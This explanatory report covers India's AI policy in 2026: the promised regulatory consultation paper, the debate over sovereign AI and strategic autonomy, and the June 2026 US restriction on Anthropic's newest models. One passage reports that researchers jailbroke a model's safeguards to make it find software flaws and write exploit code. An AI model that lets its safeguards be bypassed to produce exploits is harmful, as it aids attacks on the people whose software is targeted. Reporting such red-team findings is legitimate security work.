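# India's AI strategy in October 2026: sovereign AI, data-transfer risk and open source

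## What India announced in October 2026

India's government pays for computing power, datasets and home-grown models for artificial intelligence (AI), and it is deciding what rules AI companies and their customers should follow. As late as December 2025, it told Parliament that existing laws were enough. But on 8 October 2026 Ashwini Vaishnaw, the minister for electronics and information technology, said the time had come for an AI regulatory framework and promised a consultation paper within 30 days. The paper had not been published by 6 December.

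The promise came during a wider debate about how far India should depend on foreign AI. Along with the consultation paper, accounts of the country's strategy that autumn included four other ideas: that proprietary foreign models carry data-transfer risks, that India needs "strategic autonomy", that it should favour open-source models, and that AI could add $1.7 trillion to the economy by 2035. These came from different sources at different times, and most predate the speech.

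### The ministry, the mission and the models

The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY), headed by Vaishnaw, leads the government's work on AI. S. Krishnan, the ministry's secretary, is its most senior civil servant. Much of what people treat as India's position on foreign AI comes from him rather than from Vaishnaw.

MeitY's main spending programme is the IndiaAI Mission, which pays for computing power, datasets, Indian models and skills. The Cabinet approved it in March 2024 with a budget of ₹10,371.92 crore (about 104 billion rupees) over five years (Lokmat Times, 2025). By October 2025 the programme had 38,000 GPUs (the chips that train and run AI models) in service, according to the Press Information Bureau, the government's press office.

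The argument about foreign models depends on what a model's weights are. When someone uses a large language model, software turns their text into numbers, combines these with billions of numbers stored in the model, and calculates which piece of text is likely to come next. The stored numbers are the weights. The developer sets them during training, adjusting them repeatedly until the model predicts its training text well and answers in the way the developer wants. When training ends, the weights are a set of files. Anyone who has the files and enough computing power can run the model or train it further for their own purposes.

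The owner of a proprietary model keeps those files. For example, customers of Anthropic's Claude usually send their questions and any attached documents over the internet to machines that Anthropic or its cloud partners run, so the data leaves the customer's premises. The owner can also change the model, raise the price or stop serving a customer.

The developer of an open-weight model publishes the files for download. A ministry in Delhi could run such a model on its own servers with no connection to the developer, who could not take the copy back. The ministry would first need to obtain the servers.

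Strictly, "open source" also requires the developer to release enough of the code, and enough information about the training data, for others to study, change and share the model, under a licence that allows this. The German development ministry (BMZ)'s *Policy Brief on Open source AI in India* (2026) treats openness as a matter of degree across data, code and weights. This is useful for interpreting statements by Indian officials, who often say "open source" when only the weights are public.

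### The speech of 8 October

Vaishnaw was speaking in New Delhi at the India launch of the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026*, which is about AI. *India to release AI regulation consultation paper within 30 days, says Vaishnaw* (Aryan, 2026) lists five themes for the coming paper: safety and security, a human-first approach, skilling and reskilling, inclusion, and limits on harm.

A consultation paper has no legal force. A government uses one to set out a problem and invite comment before it drafts anything binding, and Vaishnaw said this one would form the basis for the regulations. IANS's *Govt coming out with paper on AI regulations next month* (2026) quotes him saying he would "request the department to come out with" a paper focused on regulation. This wording suggests that MeitY still had most of the writing to do, and thirty days was a short time to do it.

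The New Indian Express' *AI regulation framework in a month, safety and deepfakes key focus* (2026) shows what he meant by safety. He called deepfakes, convincing fake images, audio or video, a "nuisance which can cause huge problems in society", and said people were finding them increasingly hard to tell from genuine material. He also named cybersecurity, harm to users and psychological disorders. Most of these dangers come from how people use AI or how it affects its users. His list does not include the loss of human control over very capable systems, which is a large part of what AI researchers mean by safety.

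Vaishnaw said, "The industry has to take the primary responsibility." He also repeated the term "techno-legal" approach, which the government has used for some time. The idea is that law alone cannot control AI, so the state should combine legal duties with technical tools that make those duties workable.

Deepfakes show why someone might want both legal rules and technical tools. In February 2026 the government amended its IT rules to require online platforms to remove AI-generated content within three hours once a court or competent authority has flagged it, The New Indian Express noted. But somebody first has to establish quickly that a video is synthetic, which takes detection software. The IndiaAI Mission is funding some under the heading "Safe & Trusted AI", along with projects on bias, privacy and risk assessment, according to IANS. It is much less obvious how the approach would work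 for harms that are harder to detect, such as the psychological effects of prolonged use, and Vaishnaw's published remarks do not explain it.

In the speech, Vaishnaw described plans to secure computing power and said the government would draw up a panel of approved companies and startups instead of awarding AI contracts directly. Firms on the panel could then bid when central or state departments wanted an AI system. The panel could give the government leverage over foreign suppliers, because whoever sets the entry conditions decides which models officials may buy. Vaishnaw did not present it that way, and spoke instead of safe and well-defined use.

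### From existing laws to a new one

The older policy dates from 5 November 2025, when MeitY released its AI Governance Guidelines, with seven principles and recommendations in six areas. On 19 December the government told the Rajya Sabha, the upper house of Parliament, that India could rely on existing laws and industry regulators, and did not need a single law across all sectors at that stage. EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026), which recounts the statement, adds that the government thought the Information Technology Act and data-protection laws could address many of the risks. Under this approach, a bank that uses AI to refuse loans answers to the banking regulator, as it would if a clerk had refused them.

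The Finance Ministry took a similar position in January 2026 in the Economic Survey, its annual review of India's economy. It argued for acting in stages, allowing room for experiment first.

The guidelines left room for new legislation, though. They recommended reviewing existing laws for gaps on liability, data protection, copyright, content authentication and the misuse of generative AI, which could lead to new laws. By 4 August 2026 the government was actively considering an AI law and a broader regulatory framework, according to Rediff's *Why India Needs Strategic Autonomy In AI Ecosystem* (2026), a report of a speech by Krishnan. So the change was under way at least two months before Vaishnaw announced it.

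On 23 October, at the NDTV World Summit in New Delhi, he said that the risks of AI warranted a law as well as additional regulation. On 8 October he had spoken of a framework and regulations, which could have meant new rules under existing statutes. Mathrubhumi's *India to Start Consultations on Artificial Intelligence Regulation Soon* (2026), a report in Malayalam, also reports him saying that consultations on legislation would begin in the coming weeks.

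Vaishnaw named banking, manufacturing, services, finance and insurance as sectors that were adopting AI quickly, but set out no obligations for them. He wanted human oversight to cover AI systems and their uses. He also urged the three or four countries with the strongest AI ecosystems to agree on shared principles for evaluating AI. EconoTimes noted that he did not say what had changed the government's mind.

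He was vaguer about timing than before. With fifteen of the thirty days left, he said only that the paper was due "in the coming weeks".

Four weeks after the original deadline of 7 November, Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026) reported the delay and the ministry's reason. The newspaper linked the timing to global concerns over AI and encryption, the scrambling that keeps bank transfers and private messages secret. This explanation comes from a single report.

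This reason doesn't quite fit the October speech, because MeitY could have consulted on deepfakes and the duties of platforms whatever the newest models can do. Perhaps the ministry is widening the paper to cover the dangers of the most capable systems, which would be a real change from what Vaishnaw described. Perhaps it was simply late. Either way, the reason could apply indefinitely, since advanced models will keep developing. Until MeitY publishes something, the minister's speeches are the best evidence of what an Indian AI law would contain, and they include no draft provisions.

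### Who said what, and when

The Press Information Bureau published the $1.7 trillion figure on 12 October 2025, almost a year before Vaishnaw's speech, and repeated it on 30 December 2025. The figure equals the gap between two growth paths to 2035 that ETV Bharat attributes to NITI Aayog, the government's policy think-tank. It has no traceable connection to the consultation paper, and no official source is known to have repeated it in October 2026.

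The data-transfer warning cannot be traced to a statement by a named official in October 2026. IANS's report of the 8 October speech does not mention foreign models, and neither Aryan nor The New Indian Express includes them in its list of themes.

On 31 October, MeitY's Krishnan unveiled a handbook on the "Data Empowerment and Protection Architecture" for AI training, as Hindustan Times reported in *Govt rolls out data-sharing framework to boost AI training while protecting privacy* (2026). It covers how organisations can share data to train AI without giving up privacy, which is a separate problem from what a foreign company might learn from Indian users of its model.

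The worry predates October 2026. Bordoloi (2025) wrote in *GoI afraid of using foreign GenAI in absence of Indian ones?*, a signed commentary from November 2025, that the government could find no generative AI tool it trusted because all of them were foreign. His example is a senior defence official who keeps asking a language model about hypersonic missiles. The questions alone would reveal something to an observer, even if the official never uploaded a secret document. Indian reports call this "inference risk"; a plainer name is query profiling. AllMind AI's *Red flags in Govt*, a machine-written news summary and so a weak source, uses the term and mentions a Finance Ministry directive that bans foreign AI tools on official devices.

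The closest match in time is Business Standard's *Govt likely to push for use of domestic AI models in critical sectors* (2026), published on 9 November 2026, a month after Vaishnaw's speech. It reported that the government may ask sectors such as defence and aerospace to put Indian models first and avoid foreign companies' frontier systems, the most capable models of the day. This is a possible policy for certain sectors, not an official's warning or a general objection to foreign AI. There is good evidence of distrust of foreign models inside the Indian government, but not that a particular person gave the October warning.

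The record on open source is mixed. The Economic Survey of January 2026 said that India's AI development must rest on "open and interoperable systems" to support collaboration and shared innovation. *Evolution of the AI Ecosystem in India*, a summary of the Survey's AI chapter by the coaching firm Vision IAS, says the chapter contrasts proprietary "black boxes", which leave users dependent on outside vendors, with open-source models, which avoid that lock-in but have quality-control problems.

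Krishnan has been more guarded. He told NDTV that many people had at first advised India to use open-source models and focus on applications rather than build its own sovereign model. He called this "fairly sound advice", but said that after talking to experts at home and abroad, the government had concluded that India needed to be able to build models itself in some areas.

By May 2026, senior government officials and technology experts were warning in ThePrint's *Indian AI firms staring at a structural trap* (2026) that Indian companies were either building on open-source models that would soon stop improving or renting AI from foreign clouds. They thought India could be shut out of both. Indian officials favour open-source models for the independence they give, but some doubt that the supply will last.

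Krishnan is the clear source of "strategic autonomy". He spoke several times in the summer of 2026 about the danger of relying on others. On 25 June, in Washington, he discussed India's wish for assurances that American AI would not be cut off abruptly, according to ANI's *India Seeks US Assurance on AI Tech Access Reliability* (2026). On 13 July, at the release of a report on digital threats to banks and payment firms, he said there was "no other option but to build domestic capacity" in AI, according to The Pioneer's *Build AI, cybersecurity to tackle rising threats* (2026).

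Three weeks later, on 4 August, he spoke at the launch of an AI model evaluation platform that AI4Bharat, a research initiative at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, had helped to build. He said the word "sovereign" "has a particular context", and that for India "the appropriate term would be strategic autonomy". By that he meant that India would have enough capability at home and not depend too much on any single source, while remaining part of global supply chains.

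## What officials mean by sovereign AI and strategic autonomy

Krishnan's speech of 4 August 2026 is the fullest official account of strategic autonomy in AI. He called for capability at home, a place in trusted supply chains and no heavy reliance on any one source or location. Rediff reported that he also said India should make itself an indispensable part of the global AI value chain.

That aim concerns bargaining power, because other countries will hesitate to cut India off if they need something from it. Krishnan thought India could supply AI applications to the rest of the world. He did not want the country to build everything in isolation, according to NDTV's *India's IT Secretary Says Humans Must Always Remain In The Loop*.

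The definition gives a direction for policy, but neither account of the speech specifies how much domestic capability is enough or what share of a system one company may provide. An official choosing a supplier therefore could not use the definition to judge whether a particular purchase meets it.

Sovereign AI, in the plain sense, is AI that a country can build, run, change and govern without another country's permission. Few countries have complete sovereignty, so it makes sense to ask how much a country has and in which parts of the technology. Indian officials often use the word more loosely. *India AI Stack* (2026), from the Press Information Bureau (PIB), uses "sovereign" to describe models that Indian startups build with subsidised computing power, and also the purpose of a secure government cluster of 3,000 GPUs. A March 2026 MeitY memorandum on choosing cloud services recommends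 "sovereign cloud providers" for sensitive work without explaining what makes a provider sovereign.

That last example comes from IANS's *Experts examine how AI sovereignty should be defined and measured in India* (2026), a report on a roundtable that the think-tank Chintan Research Foundation and the law firm Ikigai Law held in Delhi. The report also cites an analysis of 55 central-government documents that found no definition of AI or technological sovereignty, no criteria for assessing it and no roadmap. In procurement, a company can call almost any product sovereign if the buyer has no definition to check the claim against.

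Krishnan still uses the word. In *India has potential to become global use case capital for AI*, he speaks of both building sovereign capabilities and achieving strategic autonomy, and he seems to treat the capabilities as a means to autonomy. In November 2025 he described a "dual approach" of welcoming foreign technology while building capacity at home, according to The Tribune's *We are not a closed economy*. In IANS's *India must move early on physical AI, robotics to build deep-tech edge* (2026), published on 4 December, he also urges India to develop its own robotics products and not just support innovations from elsewhere.

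### Two older traditions

The term "strategic autonomy" comes from Indian foreign policy. During the Cold War, India followed a policy of non-alignment, declining to join either the American or the Soviet bloc. Strategic autonomy, its successor, is the idea that India should decide its position issue by issue and keep working relations with powers that oppose each other. India buys Russian weapons and also belongs to the Quad, a group with the United States, Japan and Australia. Krishnan has applied the term to hardware as well as AI. Biometric Update's *India pushes for strategic autonomy in biometrics, DPI and AI* quotes him saying that India had started with telecom equipment and CCTV cameras and might have to extend the policy to a few more areas.

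Self-reliance is a separate tradition from strategic autonomy. AI Now Institute's *Analyzing India's AI Industrial Policy* notes that it has guided Indian industrial policy since the 1950s. The present government promotes it as Atma Nirbhar Bharat, "Self-Reliant India". The two aims can conflict. A country that buys chips only from its single domestic chipmaker is self-reliant, but it has less autonomy than a country with three dependable foreign suppliers, because it has no alternative if that chipmaker fails.

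Strategic autonomy in foreign policy also depends on having rival suppliers to choose from. Most frontier AI suppliers are American or Chinese, and India has been wary of Chinese technology since a deadly border clash in 2020, after which it banned dozens of Chinese apps. India therefore has fewer options when buying sensitive AI systems than when buying arms. This makes domestic capability more important in AI than the foreign-policy idea of autonomy alone would suggest.

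### Location, ownership and the power to keep going

People who call a system sovereign may mean that its data stays in India, that its servers are in India, that Indians own the model, or that the system would keep running if a supplier withdrew. A system can meet any one of these conditions without meeting the others.

A hospital can store its records in Mumbai while its software sends a copy of each one abroad for processing. Even if the hospital insists on processing in India, the servers may belong to an American company that can suspend the service. An Indian company may own a model but run it on a rented American cloud. A foreign model can keep working in India after its developer has left, provided that someone in India has the weights and the machines to run it.

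The roundtable's participants thought India should judge a system more by whether the country can securely operate, audit, maintain and, if necessary, replace it than by where it came from. The means they listed were audit rights, software that can move between providers, installation on the customer's own premises, and the ability to switch supplier.

Belli (2026) takes a similar view in *Operationalizing AI Sovereignty Through Agency, Interoperability, and Openness*. He considers a country sovereign when it can still make choices that matter, such as changing providers, setting conditions and adapting the technology. He uses "sovereignty-washing" for projects that are called sovereign but don't add to that ability. His examples are local clouds that depend on foreign providers and "national" AI systems built on models that outsiders control.

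### Five layers, and who could withhold each

Officials divide AI into a "stack" of five layers, each of which relies on those beneath it. PIB lists them as applications, AI models, compute, data centres and network infrastructure, and energy. Vaishnaw's list has "chips" third, in place of "compute", according to Outlook Business' *IT Minister Vaishnaw Rebuttles IMF’s ‘Second-Tier’ AI Country Remark on India*. The wording matters because India can count thousands of GPUs as "compute" on the grounds that startups and universities can use them, while "chips" naturally raises the question of who makes them.

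**Applications** are the programs people use, such as a farming adviser or a translation tool. Indian companies write many of them, and no foreign government can take back the code. But an application that sends queries to a foreign model stops working if that model becomes unavailable.

**Models** are what a supplier can cut off fastest. The owner of a proprietary model can cut off its customers, and the owner's government can order it to, as the US government did in June 2026 with Anthropic's most powerful models. Neither can cut off open-weight models that somebody in India has already downloaded.

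**Compute** is India's weakest layer. Joshi (2026) notes in *Early Lessons in the Pursuit of Sovereign AI* that American firms supplied every GPU in the IndiaAI Mission's facility. India has even less choice of suppliers further up the supply chain. Abhivardhan (2026) singles out the machines that print the finest circuits and the advanced software for designing chips, where a handful of actors can shut out entire countries. The effects of a ban would be gradual, because chips already installed in India would keep working, but India would be unable to replace them or add more.

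India is trying to spread this risk. The Innovator's *Focus On AI*, which summarises work by the Brookings Institution, says the country is looking beyond Nvidia to chips from Google, AMD, Cerebras and SambaNova. This wider choice protects India from one company's prices or shortages, but all five companies are American, so a single US export order could cover them all. India has not yet diversified by Krishnan's standard, which covers places as well as companies.

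**Data centres and networks** are in India, which PIB describes as keeping infrastructure "within national jurisdiction". In the same document, PIB welcomes commitments of ₹2.9 lakh crore (2.9 trillion rupees) from Amazon, ₹1.5 lakh crore from Microsoft and ₹1.25 lakh crore from Google. Indian authorities can inspect a building that one of these companies owns, tax it or, in an emergency, take it over, but running the cloud software inside without the company's engineers would be much harder. The government's own cloud also includes foreign providers, although The Innovator reports a gradual shift towards Indian firms such as Tata, Reliance and Airtel.

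**Energy** is the layer outsiders would find hardest to withhold. India met a record peak demand of 242 gigawatts in 2025–26, with a shortage of 0.03%, according to PIB. Even if data-centre capacity grows from about 1 gigawatt to the projected 9.2 by 2030, it will equal only about 4% of that peak. Foreign suppliers of solar equipment or nuclear fuel could slow construction of new plants but couldn't switch off the grid.

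The official list leaves out some dependencies. Belli's framework has eight layers, including data, education and research, cybersecurity, and AI safety. Business Today's *India’s AI dream runs on a stack it does not control* (2026) adds software frameworks, the ready-made code that engineers use to build and train models. Nvidia, for example, owns CUDA, the software through which most AI programs use its chips, so an Indian lab that has the chips and electricity could still rely on an American company's code.

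### One health department, four arrangements

Suppose a state health department wants a model to turn doctors' notes into discharge summaries in the local language. It could use (a) an American proprietary model over the internet, (b) the same model from a data centre in India, (c) an open-weight model on Indian servers with American chips, or (d) an Indian model on those same servers. In (c) and (d), the department runs the servers itself and holds the weights.

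| | (a) US model over the internet | (b) Same model, Indian data centre | (c) Open-weight model, Indian servers | (d) Indian model, same servers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Processing happens in India | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Department can freeze or retrain the model | Only as the owner allows | Only as the owner allows | Yes | Yes, if the licence permits |
| Service survives the model owner's withdrawal | No | No | Yes | Yes |
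| Service survives a US ban on chip exports to India | Yes, if the ban covers only chips | Until the chips need replacing | Until the chips need replacing | Until the chips need replacing |
| An Indian developer can build the next version | No | No | It can adapt the model, but not count on a successor | Yes, while it has enough chips |

Moving from (a) to (b) changes where the computing happens. Patients' notes no longer have to cross a border, and Indian inspectors can visit the building. But the American company still holds the weights and can end the service, so the department is no safer from a cut-off. A good contract could require notice and help with moving to another supplier, which would reduce the disruption if the company were free to honour it.

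Continuity improves most from (b) to (c). Once the department has its own copy of the weights, it can keep producing summaries even if the developer goes bankrupt, changes its licence for future versions or obeys an order to leave India. But the department then needs engineers to run the servers, fix faults and check the model's output, work that the American company used to do. Belli warns that a state that uses open technology without people able to modify or audit it remains passively dependent, and a state health department may well lack such people.

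Going from (c) to (d) adds little to day-to-day continuity, since the servers and chips are the same. The benefit comes over years. An Indian developer knows what went into the training data, answers to Indian courts and can build a successor if foreign companies stop publishing their weights. This assumes the developer trained the model itself. If it only adapted a foreign one, its next version may depend on the foreign company too. The arrangement already exists. Joshi describes rural patients using technology from Sarvam, a government-backed Indian AI company, to get medical advice and consult doctors over WhatsApp.

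The comparison matters for a possible policy, reported by Business Standard in November, that could go as far as barring foreign frontier models from critical central and state departments. Read literally, such a rule would exclude a foreign open-weight frontier model even if it ran on a sealed government server, although (c) offers nearly all the immediate protection of (d). A rule based on who can stop the system would exclude (a) and (b) and let departments choose between (c) and (d) on quality and cost.

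### From dependence to building at home

The argument for Indian models usually begins with the danger of a cut-off. Step by step, it runs like this:

1. Indian hospitals, banks and government offices will come to rely on AI.
2. The most capable models belong to a few companies under American or Chinese law.
3. Those companies, or their governments, can withdraw the models or change the terms.
4. India could not replace a withdrawn model quickly enough to avoid serious harm.
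5. Assurances, a choice of suppliers and downloaded models would not protect India well enough.
6. India can build adequate models at a price it can afford.

In June 2026, the brokerage Bernstein argued that India should build its own AI models, as IANS's *India Urged to Build Indigenous AI Models to Avoid Dependence* (2026) reports. Bernstein warned that Indian firms relying on foreign models could end up with older technology than their competitors. It recommended building specialised language models for fields such as healthcare, industry and defence.

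There is little doubt that India will rely on AI, that foreign companies own the best models, or that they can withdraw them. The harm from a withdrawal would depend on how the model is used and how well its users have prepared. A health department could use a weaker model for discharge summaries if doctors checked them more carefully. A team defending a power grid against attackers who have the newest models might not manage with an older one. In *Why India Needs AI Sovereignty*, Srinivasan (2026) treats the ability to keep working as the whole point of sovereignty, and wants India to have tested fallback systems for critical services by 2030. Such tests would also show where the danger is serious, which is now guesswork.

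Most of the disagreement is over whether India can protect itself without building its own AI. Yadav (2026), in *The fable lesson*, thinks India's best protection is its market, the largest for AI users and developers outside the United States and China. He argues that no global AI company can ignore this market, so India should use it to bargain for access. The argument is persuasive about companies but weaker against the threat that prompted his article, because the order to restrict access came from the US government, which doesn't depend on Indian subscriptions the way Anthropic might.

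The Indian government is also bargaining with Washington. Krishnan sought assurances there in June so that India could rely on models such as Claude for its digital infrastructure, in sectors including healthcare and agriculture, according to *India Seeks US Assurance on AI Tech Access Reliability*. So the ministry that funds domestic models also hopes to keep using American ones. An assurance would cost little and help immediately, but a later administration could break it. Downloaded weights offer more secure access, though they become outdated and their developers may not publish replacements.

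Whether India can build adequate models depends on what the models have to do. Yadav says that matching frontier models would take far more computing power than India has and a chip industry it lacks, and would draw money away from its strengths. But Vaishnaw said at the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026 that smaller, focused models could handle more than 90% of uses. If he is right, India can protect most services without competing at the frontier, but the remaining uses may include the defence and security work for which officials most want independence.

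Two well-known figures in Indian technology have come to represent the opposing views. Nandan Nilekani, a co-founder of the software company Infosys, championed India as the world's "use-case capital", a country that excels at applying AI. Vivek Raghavan, a co-founder of Sarvam, warned of "technological colonisation". Business Today's *Why India's dependence on foreign AI is raising sovereignty concerns* (2026) judged that the June restriction had strengthened Raghavan's case. His warning deserves close scrutiny, though not dismissal, because he runs a company that benefits when the state buys Indian models.

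The same argument applies to chips, which the United States can also withhold and India could not replace quickly either. Anyone who thinks the mere possibility of a cut-off justifies building a model at home should also want Indian chips, then Indian machines for making them, and so on down the supply chain. At some point the cost becomes absurd, so India has to decide where to stop, then accept and manage the dependency that remains.

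### Full sovereignty and foreign partners

In a June 2026 study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Joshi concludes that even the most capable middle powers, influential countries that are less powerful than the United States or China, cannot achieve complete AI sovereignty. She compares India with the United Arab Emirates (UAE), which has reportedly spent $148 billion on AI at home and abroad since the start of 2024. The UAE first tried to use both American and Chinese technology. In 2023 the Biden administration placed it under export restrictions because of its ties to Chinese firms, and it moved closer to American suppliers. Its spending has given it influence in Washington but has also made it more reliant on the United States.

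Two countries are a small sample, but the UAE is a useful case because it has had far more money to spend than most. Its experience suggests that money alone cannot end a government's dependence on advanced chips. This is mainly an objection to the view that a country should build every layer of the AI stack itself. It is a weaker objection to India's stated policy, because Krishnan has never proposed full sovereignty.

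Joshi recommends "managed interdependence", in which a country builds capacity in selected areas and forms partnerships that reduce its exposure elsewhere. Her main example is a February 2026 agreement under which G42, an Emirati state-owned technology group, will set up a supercomputer in India with the American chip company Cerebras. Emirati capital will fund the machine, which will use American chips. Indian rules will govern its data, which must stay in the country.

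India gains computing power that it would otherwise have to pay for, but it is less clear how much autonomy it gains. Joshi cites reports that India is the first customer for a global chain of such facilities, which G42 will own and run on governments' behalf. On those terms, the data and servers would be in India, but a foreign company would own and run the facility. Washington could still delay shipments of new chips. India needs both the Emirati operator and the American supplier, so either could disrupt the arrangement.

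Nirupama Rao, a former Indian foreign secretary, calls autonomy in AI an illusion and prefers "strategic agency", the ability to shape options and make choices that others must take seriously. Prokerala's *India must build 'strategic agency' in AI, not just autonomy* (2026) reports that she wants diversified partnerships, with countries such as France, Germany and the Netherlands among the candidates. But partners reduce dependence only when one can replace another. If a project needs money from one country and chips from a second, adding partners gives more governments the power to stop it.

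Going without partners also has risks. Wyckoff, Kyosovska and colleagues (2026) warn in *Is AI sovereignty possible?* that sovereign AI can turn into protectionism, split markets and standards, and leave governments with duplicate or stranded investments. They too suggest managed interdependence. For the health department, that might mean writing its software to work with several models, keeping an open-weight one ready on its own servers, and buying the best foreign service while it is available. Belli adds that the freedom to switch is of little use without alternatives, so he wants governments to fund them as well as require common standards.

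## The risk of losing access: the US restriction of June 2026

On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered the American company Anthropic to stop foreigners from using its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic switched both off for all its customers that night. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. India's cybersecurity agency was still waiting for Mythos in mid-July and had it by early November. The episode is the best evidence that India can lose access to a foreign model overnight, but it is weaker evidence of how much harm that would do.

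### India and Mythos before the order

In early April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that was unusually good at finding security flaws in software. Attackers could use the same skill, so the company did not release the model to the public and instead gave access to roughly 50 organisations, which used it to check their own code under Project Glasswing. By June they had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing*.

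No Indian bank, government agency or technology company was among the first recipients, ThePrint noted. That worried Indian institutions, because attackers with a similar model might find flaws in their software first. Finance minister Nirmala Sitharaman called in bank heads, and MeitY opened talks with Anthropic. Bloomberg's *Nervous Indian Fintechs Push Anthropic for Access to Mythos* (2026) named the payment firms Razorpay, Pine Labs and One97, which runs Paytm, among those asking for early access. By late May, Infosys and Tata Consultancy Services (TCS), two of India's largest software companies, were testing their own products for weaknesses that Mythos might expose, according to Bloomberg's *Mythos Risk Prompts India to Test for Financial Software Flaws* (2026).

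On 2 June Anthropic said it would admit about 150 more organisations from over 15 countries. Four days later Metro Vaartha carried a news-agency report that some Indian government agencies and private firms had gained access. The report's unnamed sources put the number in single digits and did not name the organisations.

### The order of 12 June

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model. Fable 5 went to the general public with safeguards that block most cybersecurity work, and Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, went to a few Glasswing partners.

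Researchers at Amazon then found a "jailbreak", a way of getting around Fable 5's safeguards. They prompted the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the government acted after learning of their report.

The order came in a letter from Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, which reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm on a Friday. Until further notice, the company needed a licence to export or transfer either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", as quoted in News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026). Failure to comply would bring financial and civil penalties, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). A US official confirmed to Bloomberg that the Commerce Department had sent the letter.

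The order applied only to foreigners, including those living in the United States or working for Anthropic. But Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so Americans lost the models too. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) said the company's other models would keep working.

Anthropic thought the order was a mistake. It later reported that several less capable models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. The administration said Anthropic had not taken Amazon's concerns seriously, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). India had no part in this dispute, but its users lost the models because an American company and the American government disagreed about a report by another American company.

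The law firm Mayer Brown, in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), called the step unprecedented. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* casts doubt on its legality. The rule the department cited deals with military-intelligence uses by a defined set of countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, but the letter covered every foreigner. It is also unclear whether answering a question over the internet exports anything. The user receives text, not the model's weights, and the department has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The department could reply that a rival can use a model's answers to train a copy, a practice called distillation.

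A company sued over the order on 23 June, eleven days after Anthropic obeyed it. The weak legal basis of such an order therefore gives India little protection. A supplier facing penalties will usually comply first, and its customers will lose the service long before a court decides whether the government had the power to cut it off.

### How the restriction ended

The government relaxed the order in two steps. On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations, and the company restored it for a group of American ones. On 30 June the department lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5. In return, Anthropic agreed to tell the government about any malicious use it found, to search its models for security risks and fix them, and to help write standards for later models, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable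 5, clearing the model’s return* (2026). Fable 5 had been unavailable for about eighteen days.

Several news outlets attributed the reversal to criticism from industry and fear of helping foreign rivals, although The Next Web cautions that this is analysis, not an official explanation. If they are right, a future restriction could last longer. The order hurt the United States partly because Anthropic could not separate foreigners from Americans. A company that could verify nationality could keep serving Americans while shutting everyone else out, and Washington would feel less pressure at home to relent. The approved list of 26 June already worked a little like this.

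### What Indian users lost

The available numbers indicate how many Indians were exposed but don't measure the damage they suffered. India is Anthropic's second-largest market, according to Outlook Business' *Anthropic Suspends Fable 5, Mythos 5 AI Models Globally*. TCS had just agreed to give Claude to 50,000 employees across 56 countries, and Infosys had announced a partnership with Anthropic in February. But staff at both companies could still use the older Claude models.

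Fable 5 had also been on sale for only three days, so few organisations can have depended on it. Business Standard's Hindi edition said the order created difficulties for developers, security firms and other companies that had started building products around the new models. *Tech experts pitch for Sovereign AI as US blocks access* (2026), published the day after the order, found no direct impact yet, though the experts it cited called it a wake-up call.

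What happened with Mythos is less clear. *Mythos Blocked* (Chowdhury, 2026), a podcast from The Economic Times, described India as suddenly cut off just after it had gained access. *Unified Command To Tackle AI Threats* (Aryan, 2026) likewise reported that Indian agencies had briefly used Anthropic's latest models before the restriction. Yet Krishnan said on 3 July that India was still talking to the United States about joining Project Glasswing. Ten days later, according to *India Seeks Anthropic's Mythos AI for Cybersecurity Boost* (2026), he said access was under negotiation and US export controls remained a hurdle. The Commerce Department had lifted its controls on Mythos 5 two weeks before he said this.

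Perhaps a few Indian agencies had Mythos in June, but CERT-In, the Indian Computer Emergency Response Team, did not. CERT-In handles national cybersecurity and was the agency that mattered most to Krishnan. Another possibility is that lifting the controls did not automatically readmit foreign organisations. This second explanation fits Anthropic's statement on 30 June that it was still working with the US government to expand access for international partners. Free Press Journal's *India's Cybersecurity Agency CERT-In Gets Access To Anthropic's Claude Mythos* reports that ministry sources said on 3 November that CERT-In had gained access. Fable 5 had been back for four months by then.

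While it waited for Mythos, CERT-In set up a "war room" where staff used other models to test code and to find and fix flaws, so that its procedures would be ready if Mythos arrived. Krishnan said on 3 July that existing models could handle 60–70% of the testing, according to Prokerala's *India in talks with US to access Anthropic's AI model* (2026). By 13 July the same figure had become an estimate of how much of Mythos's capability these models had. The two claims are different, because a weaker model might complete most of the tests on a list and still miss the few flaws most useful to an attacker.

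### The response in Delhi and Washington

Kumar's *Govt To Double Down On Indigenous AI Infra Development*, citing The Economic Times, reports that by 15 June the Indian government had started work on a strategy for AI infrastructure under domestic control. It asked NITI Aayog to find the gaps in India's AI strategy and recommend ways to fill them. The government could then expand the IndiaAI Mission or start a new programme. It also wanted more data centres in India so that processing would stay in the country.

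Officials were also planning a single command centre under MeitY to coordinate the response to cyber threats from advanced AI. In early July, three months before Vaishnaw promised a consultation paper, a senior official told Aryan that the centre would get its powers from a new AI law the ministry was already preparing. Fear of these threats was therefore one reason for the legislation, though Vaishnaw's October speech gave more attention to deepfakes.

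Krishnan discussed access in Washington on 25 June at the second Pax Silica Summit, a meeting of countries that want more diverse and resilient AI supply chains. *India Seeks US Assurance on AI Tech Access Reliability* quotes him as saying, "We can't have abrupt cutoffs." He said the Americans had given India "an understanding" of how they would ensure that "for trusted partners, access will not be an issue".

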